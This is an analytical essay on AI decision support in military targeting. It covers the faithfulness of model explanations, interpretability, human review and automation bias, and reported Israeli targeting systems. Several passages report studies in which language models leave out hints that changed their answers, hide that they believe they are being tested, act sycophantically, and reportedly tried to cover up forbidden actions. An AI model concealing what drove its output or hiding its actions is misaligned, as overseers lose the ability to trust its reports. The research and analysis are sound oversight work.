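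Finally, a language model can write a paragraph of reasons, which is the easiest kind of explanation to read but the hardest to check. If the model receives only the score and the target folder, it cannot tell how the ranking program reached 92 percent. It will still produce a fluent explanation, based on whatever in the folder looks suspicious. Developers can avoid this by giving the language model the weights the ranking program actually used and having it only put them into words. When the language model makes the recommendation itself, there are no such weights to give it, and its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its answer.

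### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something that should matter according to the explanation, or something the explanation leaves out, and checking whether the output changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what an image network has learned. They replaced the learned numbers in trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, until the networks could no longer recognise anything. A faithful heat map should then have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same picture. They were mostly tracing the edges in the photograph, which gives a sensible-looking result even for a network that recognises nothing.

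Research has followed a similar course with language models that write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that answers depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

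In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is a poor sign that an explanation is faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while demonstrably using it.

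*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer, making 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model's answer changed to the one in the hint, which happened 10,276 times. According to another AI model used as a judge, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in about 70 percent of these cases overall, from 40 percent for the worst model to 90 percent for the best. Model size made little difference.

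The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 54% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 70% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 78% |
| "Someone obtained this answer without authorisation" | 79% |

The two hints at the top most resemble influences that are common in a headquarters. A target folder usually contains an earlier classification of the building, and a senior officer may have said it is a workshop. Models in Young's test were most likely to leave out these influences. Military lawyers have begun to worry about the same tendency. In *AI in the battlefield*, van Turennout reports that Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has studied "sycophantic" military assistants,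 which tell their users what they want to hear.

Young's percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. With his other classifier, which accepted any mention of a hint, the figure for the professor hint was 97 percent instead of 54. A model can write that a professor favours answer C and then claim to have chosen C through its own analysis. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, therefore treats acknowledgment, which is mentioning the hint, separately from faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 75 percent in Young's test against 39 in the earlier one, partly because his hints were more explicit. The models date from 2025 and early 2026 and were answering exam questions, not reading target folders. The results are good evidence that stated reasons can omit a decisive influence, but they don't provide a rate that a commander could apply to a current system.

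Where the reasoning appears also matters. Many models produce a long working text, which the user may never see, and then a short answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the working text in about 87 percent of Young's influenced cases, but in the final answer in only 29 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so an officer who read only its final answers would have missed every mention. Testers and investigators should therefore have the working text, even if the officer has no time to read it.

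*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, as well as work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the steps, measures their effect on what follows, and links the steps' influence to the difficulty of the task. A model that has to reconstruct a week of truck movements from 40 reports may need its written reasoning, while one that only has to say whether a building resembles a workshop may have the answer before it starts writing.

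For some questions, developers can avoid the problem by having the model write a database query and running it to get the answer. Lyu and colleagues proposed a version of this method in which a model translates a question into code. An analyst who asks how many trucks arrived after midnight then gets a number from a procedure that anyone can inspect and rerun. The method does not work for deciding whether the trucks suggest a workshop, because nobody can write that judgment as a query.

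### How well researchers can look inside a model

If a model's own account is unreliable, the alternative is to examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. The most ambitious aim of this work, called interpretability research, has been to break a network into components that people can understand and to describe how those components produce each output. A tester with such a description could see whether the model had treated the wall around a yard as a sign of a workshop.

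Two leading laboratories have moved away from that aim. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to methods that solve particular safety problems. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing need to find out why models misbehave, since Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

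Lindsey also argues that the problem is urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments on older models may therefore understate how much a current model leaves out of its written reasoning.

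The most promising substitute translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations. Anthropic used this method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method might likewise reveal that a general's opinion influenced a targeting assistant's recommendation, even if the recommendation never mentions the general.

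But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable text, so a description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. An army that runs a model on a classified network would need its own copies of such monitors, and people with the clearance and skill to read them.

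Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, almost no individual unit seemed to represent anything recognisable. After ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for the image recognition that armies use, testers could learn much more about why a program confuses a crane with a launcher. They would still need other evidence to establish what the building beside the crane is used for.

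### Wood's case against requiring explanations

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks armies overrate explainable AI. He accepts that it helps engineers train systems and find faults, but he objects to treating it as a condition for responsible use in the field.

Wood begins with weapons that contain little or no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals needs to be predictable, and its crew can learn when it works even if they can't explain its electronics. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack, and a list of every possible reason for an attack would be too long to review beforehand. Where a person can intervene, Wood argues that a short explanation leaves out the subtle factors that cause mistakes, while a full one takes too long and requires an engineer's training.

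Explanations might even make matters worse, because commanders could believe that anyone with general training can operate any system that comes with explanations, and officials could treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable. Wood would prefer handlers to train with one particular system for a long time, as soldiers do with combat dogs. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but a stranger who had heard him describe all six would still see only a dog sniffing. An animal psychologist may know more than a handler about why dogs behave as they do, yet predict the behavior of that handler's dog less well.

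Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and doubts that a more explainable combat system would have prevented it. His later article, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2025), adds that people can control a system by limiting where and how they use it, without watching it the whole time.

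Sullivan, writing a few months after Wood's first article and without mentioning it, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion on legal grounds. He argues that commanders will struggle to meet their duty to verify a target if they don't know which information produced the recommendation or how the program weighed it. He is most worried about proportionality, where an opaque program might build in a value for military advantage that no commander chose. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to make systems explainable and auditable from the design stage onwards. The ICRC raises the practical concern that when one system merges several analyses into a single output, the user can only decide whether to trust the system.

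The legal argument is strong for systems that propose targets and weaker for the weapons Wood starts with. A missile that homes in on radar follows a signal that civilians rarely emit. No comparable signal distinguishes a drone workshop from a furniture store, so someone has to weigh the evidence. In planned targeting, that person may have days to decide, so Wood's point about the pace of combat loses much of its force. He also assumes that armies will set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing real targets. A command that wants 1,000 targets a day may instead accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer targets.

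The comparison with dogs is also weak because an officer may get much less feedback than a dog's owner. Buddy's owner learned the six kinds of sniffing because he could see within seconds whether there was food in the grass. An officer who approves a strike on a warehouse may never find out what was inside. Years of working with a program won't teach anyone how it behaves if nobody reports its mistakes, and long familiarity could just as easily produce misplaced trust. Handlers could get that feedback in exercises on buildings whose use is known, which would fit Wood's proposal well, though the program might behave differently on other buildings.

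Wood's example of the Vincennes only partly supports his argument. A poor interface fails to show people in time what they need to know, and a provenance list or a clear warning about doubtful data is meant to fix this. If "explanation" includes these plain displays as well as accounts of a model's inner workings, the example is an argument for better explanations.

### Choosing between 0.5 and 2 percent

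Suppose an army can buy one of two programs that propose buildings as targets. One is opaque, and 0.5 percent of its proposals were wrong in tests. The other gives faithful reasons for its proposals, but 2 percent of them were wrong. At those rates, the opaque program would propose five wrong buildings in every 1,000, and the explainable one would propose 20.

If reviewers caught none of the opaque program's mistakes, they would have to catch more than 15 of the other program's 20 for its explanations to be worth having. In practice they would catch some of the opaque program's mistakes by flying a drone over the yard or checking with another agency. If they catch a share *a* of those, they must catch a share greater than 1 − (1 − *a*)/4 with the explainable program. When *a* is 40 percent, three of the opaque program's five wrong buildings get through, so reviewers would need to catch more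 than 17 of the explainable program's 20, or 85 percent. That is a lot to ask of reviewers, and only experiments with real ones could show whether explanations help that much.

On these figures, Wood's side has the better argument, because not being able to explain a program is a poor reason to accept four times as many mistakes from another one. Testers could establish the figures fairly easily. With 1,000 confirmed cases for each program, the plausible range for the error rate would be about 0.2 to 1.2 percent for the opaque program and 1.2 to 3.1 percent for the other, so testers could be fairly sure which was better.

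But they would be sure only for buildings like those in the test. Suppose the opaque program is wrong on 10 percent of its proposals in bombed districts, which the test left out. Suppose also that officers who can see the other program's reasons notice when it starts treating rubble as evidence of a workshop, and so keep its error rate at 2 percent. The opaque program then becomes the worse choice once about one proposal in six comes from a bombed district (0.5 × 5/6 + 10 × 1/6 is just over 2). Nobody would know about the change unless someone was checking the results on the ground.

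The army may not have to choose between performance and explainability. Sullivan calls the trade-off a common belief and writes that opaque models may or may not perform better. Rudin argues that developers can often match the accuracy of opaque models with interpretable ones, at least for data in the form of named records. The ranking program uses such data, so its developer should have to show that an interpretable version does worse. Rudin's claim is harder to defend for image recognition. Where the trade-off is real, Kwik and van Engers (2023) also treat it as something to weigh, and in *Performance or Explainability* they derive a guideline for doing so from the existing law of war.

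The army could buy the more accurate, opaque program and still require a provenance list with every proposal, because the platform can record an image's date and source even if nobody understands how the network reads it. The commander would not know why the program gave a figure of 92 percent, but would know that the phone record was 14 months old and could have someone check it. For a planned strike in a district like those in the test, the opaque program with such a list is the better purchase. In a district unlike any of them, the figure of 0.5 percent no longer applies, and the explainable program is safer because its users have some chance of noticing that it has begun to fail.

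## Whether human approval is a real safeguard

Whichever program the army buys, some wrong proposals will reach the officers who approve strikes, so much depends on how many they catch. American leaders speak confidently of this last check. On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, he said AI tools could cut work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. President Trump told Time magazine in April that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

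Retired commanders take a similar view. David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, also favours using AI to help select targets.

Critics answered these assurances at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that can't pass legislation itself. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough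 to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times, 2026).

Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because a person can make every final decision and still miss most of the mistakes. Outsiders can't easily find out whether this is happening. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress doesn't see enough detail to know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes, and that he wasn't looking for that detail (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

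### Three phrases for human control

In engineering terms, a person is "in the loop" if the system stops and waits for them to act. A person "on the loop" watches a system that continues unless someone interrupts it. An officer is in the loop whether they approve a strike after five seconds or after studying the file all day. An investigator can use a log to check that a person was in the loop, but can't tell from it whether the officer thought about the target.

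Campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer the term "meaningful human control", partly because it excludes approval given without real judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, includes the requirement that a system's speed and scale stay within what its users can mentally handle. By that standard, an officer who has to review 300 files an hour has no meaningful control. But governments have not agreed on a definition, so an army can call its own procedures meaningful if it thinks they are.

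US Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained at the UN that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack may have to let a defensive gun fire by itself, so the captain's judgment lies in deciding when to switch it on. This need for speed is a sensible reason for flexibility, but it doesn't apply to a warehouse that has been on a target list for weeks.

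*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent by the advocacy group ARI to the House and Senate armed services committees, objects that the phrase is undefined and argues that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. A House proposal would extend the directive to software that only recommends targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change."

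Some legislators use all three ideas at once. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill to prevent lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", and then adds the American phrase about judgment. Read literally, the "or" would allow the five-second approval, since somebody was in the loop.

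### What an approval needs to count as a judgment

To catch a wrong target and stop the strike, an officer needs enough time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse. More of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, if the target folder describes the person who lived at the address last year, an officer with no other source won't discover the error, even with six hours to review the folder.

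The time needed depends on the case. Confirming that nothing has changed at a missile base that analysts have watched for years may take five minutes. Reviewing the warehouse takes longer, because somebody has to ask what the trucks are carrying and whether the clinic is open.

Independent information means evidence that could be right when the program is wrong, such as a drone picture taken that morning. A summary that a language model wrote from the program's own inputs isn't independent, even if the officer reads every word of it, and neither is the agreement of a colleague who has already seen the program's score.

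A competent reviewer knows the region, the law and the particular program, including the kinds of building it tends to misidentify. Seniority is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because a colonel with thirty years of service may not know that the program treats walled yards as military.

An officer's authority to refuse a target depends partly on what happens after a refusal. If refusing requires a written justification and approving requires only a click, tired people will approve. An army can reverse this by requiring a reason for each approval and treating any unfinished review as a refusal. It can also seriously undermine human review by telling staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. If an officer follows that instruction and approves a bad target, the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

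### A thousand targets and twenty reviewers

Suppose a command receives 1,000 proposed targets a day and has 20 reviewers, each of whom works one 12-hour shift. Each reviewer has to check 50 targets, which leaves 14.4 minutes per target. If meals, briefings and handovers take two hours of the shift, the time falls to 12 minutes. If two people also have to check each target, it falls to six.

The staffing is invented, but the tempo is plausible. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley declared under oath a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day, which would give the same reviewers 28.8 minutes per target. Katrina Manson reports that the platform with language models has a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, which would give them less than three minutes per target.

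Fourteen minutes is enough to read a short folder, check the dates and compare the coordinates with the no-strike list. It is rarely enough to get a drone over the yard or hear back from the vetting agencies, which normally have 48 hours to answer even an urgent request.

An average also doesn't show how a command divides its time. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are military bases that agencies vetted earlier, five minutes each might be enough to check a recent picture of them. That would take 4,500 minutes and leave 99 minutes for each of the 100 new proposals. If reviewers instead take the files in order of arrival, the furniture store gets the same quarter of an hour as the missile base. A fast campaign is therefore less alarming when most of its targets were vetted earlier and someone has kept their files up to date. An army that wants to reassure people should publish how many of its targets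 were new.

Twenty people with Maven are claimed to have matched a cell of more than 2,000 from 2003, but a cell that size would have much more time for each target. Two thousand people on 12-hour shifts could spend 24 hours of work on each of 1,000 targets, a hundred times as much as 20 people could. Even if only 3 percent of that time went on analysis, as in Drew Cukor's estimate, that would be about 43 minutes per target, three times what the 20 reviewers have for all their work on it. This comparison is only an illustration, because the real 2003 cell had a different workload and many of its members weren't analysts.

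Some of the staff saved could be used to give each target a longer review. The command would need 84 reviewers to spend a full hour on each of the 1,000 targets. That is four times the hypothetical staff but still about 4 percent of the old headquarters' 2,000. An army could therefore review each target for longer than 14 minutes without returning to a headquarters of that size, unless it has already used the whole saving to work faster.

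### How people respond to a machine's advice

Time helps only if reviewers use it to question the recommendation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can weaken a user's control over an AI system, because people may favour its suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further, arguing that the main risk of military AI comes from how people use the technology more than from the technology itself.

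The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Military accidents include examples of both failures. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, after its automated identification failed and crews followed their practice of relying on the automatic settings. Some researchers think that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner and that the crew overrode it.

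*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject with a military task. It recruited 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

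People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. The chance of switching after its advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence in people who know a little. If so, a half-day course on a targeting platform could prepare a reviewer worse than either no training or extensive training. But the study compared different people at one point in time and didn't train anyone, so it can't show that training would change how readily a person follows the AI.

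The experiment's main measure also counts a switch to the right answer the same as a switch to the wrong one. And many participants were close to guessing. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what influences people than of how often a trained analyst would accept a mistake.

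#### The test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested participants more like the people who would approve targets. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer.

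The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures understate how readily both groups accepted wrong advice, because about half of the advice was right and couldn't lead to this error. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were about twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

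The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a serious waste of a good program. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had nothing to switch to. Five easier rounds per cadet, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, would give about 524 trials in all, and the paper counts 516.

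Cadets also switched more often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told it was still in training (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. That might be true outside the laboratory, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate. The result could equally mean that officers will trust a program more because they are told it was tested.

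The results are still encouraging. The researchers describe them as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military group, and they go against the fear that officers will accept whatever a screen shows them. The cadets had more experience with AI than the civilians and scored higher in practice, 77 percent against 52, but neither difference explained the gap in the adjusted figures. Training may explain it, but the study didn't test that. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and no lives depended on their answers.

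Conditions in a targeting cell are harder in at least two ways. Every participant in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, while an officer usually opens a file that already has a score. The experiment therefore couldn't measure what people fail to notice when a system raises no alarm. The second difference is the machine's error rate. At 2 percent, a reviewer with 50 files a day meets one bad file per shift on average, and could approve everything and be right 49 times out of 50. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching errors as the software improves.

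#### People and AI together

Experiments outside the military show that adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For example, in a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another test, with pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

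Most of these experiments scored overall accuracy, which treats every mistake as equally bad, so they don't establish that an army with a very accurate program should remove the reviewer. A reviewer who can only refuse targets can't add a civilian building to the list, so this arrangement can save civilians even if it lowers overall accuracy. Some refusals will spare real military targets, which is dangerous if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire. The bird experiment is the more useful guide for a designer, because the people in it evidently knew things the AI didn't.

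### Whether explanations make reviewers more careful

A program that gives reasons with its proposals might help reviewers catch more mistakes. Research gives this hope only conditional support.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. The explanations seem to have worked as persuasion, and a fluent paragraph about night deliveries could persuade an officer in the same way.

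Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations do help in some conditions. Participants solved mazes with an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In hard mazes, they accepted its wrong answers less often when it also highlighted its path, because following a drawn line is much quicker than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation is useful when it makes checking easier.

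That fits the summary by Kahn and colleagues, who write that the best designs push users to engage critically and verify the output independently, while simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can encourage misplaced trust. It also favours the provenance list over the written paragraph, because a reviewer can check "Phone record, 14 months old" in a minute but has nothing to check in "The pattern of activity is consistent with military production."

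Designers can also make people think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, such as asking people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. It reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least. A targeting platform could show the reviewer recent images of the warehouse, ask what the building is, and only then show the 92 percent. This would take two or three of the 14 minutes, and commanders would have to put up with complaints. The cadets at West Point also made their own judgment first, which may be one reason they did well.

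### Mistakes the reviewer shares with the program

Even a careful reviewer can catch only the mistakes that show in the material available for review. Suppose 2 percent of the program's proposals are wrong, so 1,000 proposals include 20 civilian buildings. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of them, two get through, and the final error rate is 0.2 percent. The cadets' 8.3 percent makes a 90 percent catch rate seem realistic, at least when the image contains enough information to identify the mistake.

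Now suppose that half of the 20 mistakes come from data the reviewer also uses. The database wrongly lists the furniture store as a weapons depot, so the program proposes it, and the reviewer checks the same database and finds the same listing. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of these mistakes, nine of the ten get through. One of the other ten also gets through, for a total of ten, or 1 percent. The reviewer approves five times as many civilian buildings as before, despite being just as diligent.

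In general, the error rate after review is *e* × [(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *s*(1 − *d*)], where *e* is the program's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that lie in shared data, *c* is the share of ordinary errors the reviewer catches, and *d* is the share of shared errors the reviewer catches. Once the reviewer is good at catching ordinary errors, most of the remaining errors are shared ones. The table compares some ways to spend money on reducing them.

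| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|
| No review | 20 |
| One reviewer who catches 90% of all errors | 2 |
| The same reviewer, with half the errors in shared data | 10 |
| A second reviewer with the same data | about 9 |
| One reviewer with a fresh source that exposes 60% of the shared errors | 5 |

Only one ordinary mistake remains after the first review, and the second reviewer very probably catches it. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer recognises the same shared mistakes as the first and misses the same nine. Better training has the same limit, because a reviewer who caught every ordinary mistake would still approve nine wrong targets. Adding a reviewer is the usual remedy after an accident, but in this example a drone flight is as useful as several extra reviewers.

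The shares of 50 and 10 percent are invented, and no army has published real ones, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these figures. Any platform that puts all the evidence on one screen makes shared errors more likely, because the program, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander work from the same records. A single database stops a planner from using yesterday's no-strike list, but it also removes the chance that somebody's separate notes will contradict the shared records.

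A bill in Congress from Jacobs and her colleagues would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. A database entry that an analyst typed in 2019 would qualify, even though it may be the record that caused the program's error. Fresh drone video would be much better evidence, even if software had helped to pick out the trucks. A rule requiring commanders to check when and how someone obtained the second source, and whether the program had already used it, would catch more mistakes.

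An army could also measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming one. Airport security services project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether staff notice them. A command could add ten invented target files with deliberate mistakes to each day's 1,000, with a software block to keep them from reaching pilots. After 30 days it would have 300 test cases. If reviewers had caught 270, their true catch rate for such mistakes would probably be between 86 and 93 percent. Some of the files would need errors in the underlying records, such as an outdated entry for a building that has changed hands, or the test would measure only the easier part of the job. The tests would also give reviewers more than one bad file to find per shift, which might keep them alert.

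The number of real refusals is a cruder measure, but it takes almost no effort to collect. If 20 of every 1,000 proposals were wrong, reviewers who caught 90 percent of them would refuse at least 18, and the reviewers in the example with shared data would refuse at least ten. If a headquarters approved all 1,000, either its program was almost perfect or its review did nothing, and a few dozen checks on the ground could begin to show which.

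## What is known from Gaza, Somalia and Syria

Supporters of AI in targeting often say that it finds the right targets more reliably than people do alone, and so spares civilians. Checks on the ground after strikes could test that claim. Israel has used AI decision support systems on a large scale in Gaza, and the United States brought Project Maven's image recognition to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, so there should be thousands of strikes to check.

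Accurate targeting can still kill civilians. An officer might correctly identify a fighter, then bomb him at home and kill ten civilian relatives who are with him.

### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, an army would randomly assign similar targets, such as suspected weapons stores in one city in one month, to a team with AI or a team without it. Both teams would have to follow the same rules on acceptable civilian harm, because a team that may risk 20 lives per strike will probably kill more people than one that may risk none, whatever software it has. The comparison would also require a reliable count of the dead and a record of which strikes AI had influenced.

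Total harm matters as well as harm per strike. If AI halved the civilian deaths in an average strike but let an army strike four times as often, twice as many civilians would die.

No army appears to have published anything like this. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed reports on Maven, Ukraine and Gaza, found that it is hard for anyone without privileged access to identify what an AI system contributed to a particular attack. Outsiders have to rely on officers' accounts, official denials and casualty counts.

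### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites for attack. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, reports that these include private homes where suspected militants live. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, the software uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said people used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

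+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resemble known militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often could raise the score. A second tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people on the resulting lists and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) writes only that this tool "purports" to locate people, a sensible caution because phones change hands.

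The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Sixteen soldiers and officials similarly described it to the New York Times as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an Israeli military AI centre had described a machine that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. +972 Magazine obtained the slides. The lecture makes it hard to accept that the army had no such program, but it doesn't contradict the army's other claim, that people make the final decision.

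### The reported error rate

Officers told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

This figure is a positive predictive value, because the staff sampled people whom the program had already marked. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, so an error rate of 10 percent would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the plausible range for the number wrongly marked would be roughly 2,600 to 5,200.

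The real number of mistakes could be higher. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, staff lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone. For example, if the sample came from a list of 20,000 names that was 90 percent right, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names that were 70 percent right, the longer list would be about 81 percent right, with about 7,100 mistakes. The definition of a correct answer was also loose. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, who can be affiliated with the Hamas government without being fighters.

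B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force then bombed that person at home. A staff member who checked only whether the name on the list belonged to a militant would have counted such a case as correct.

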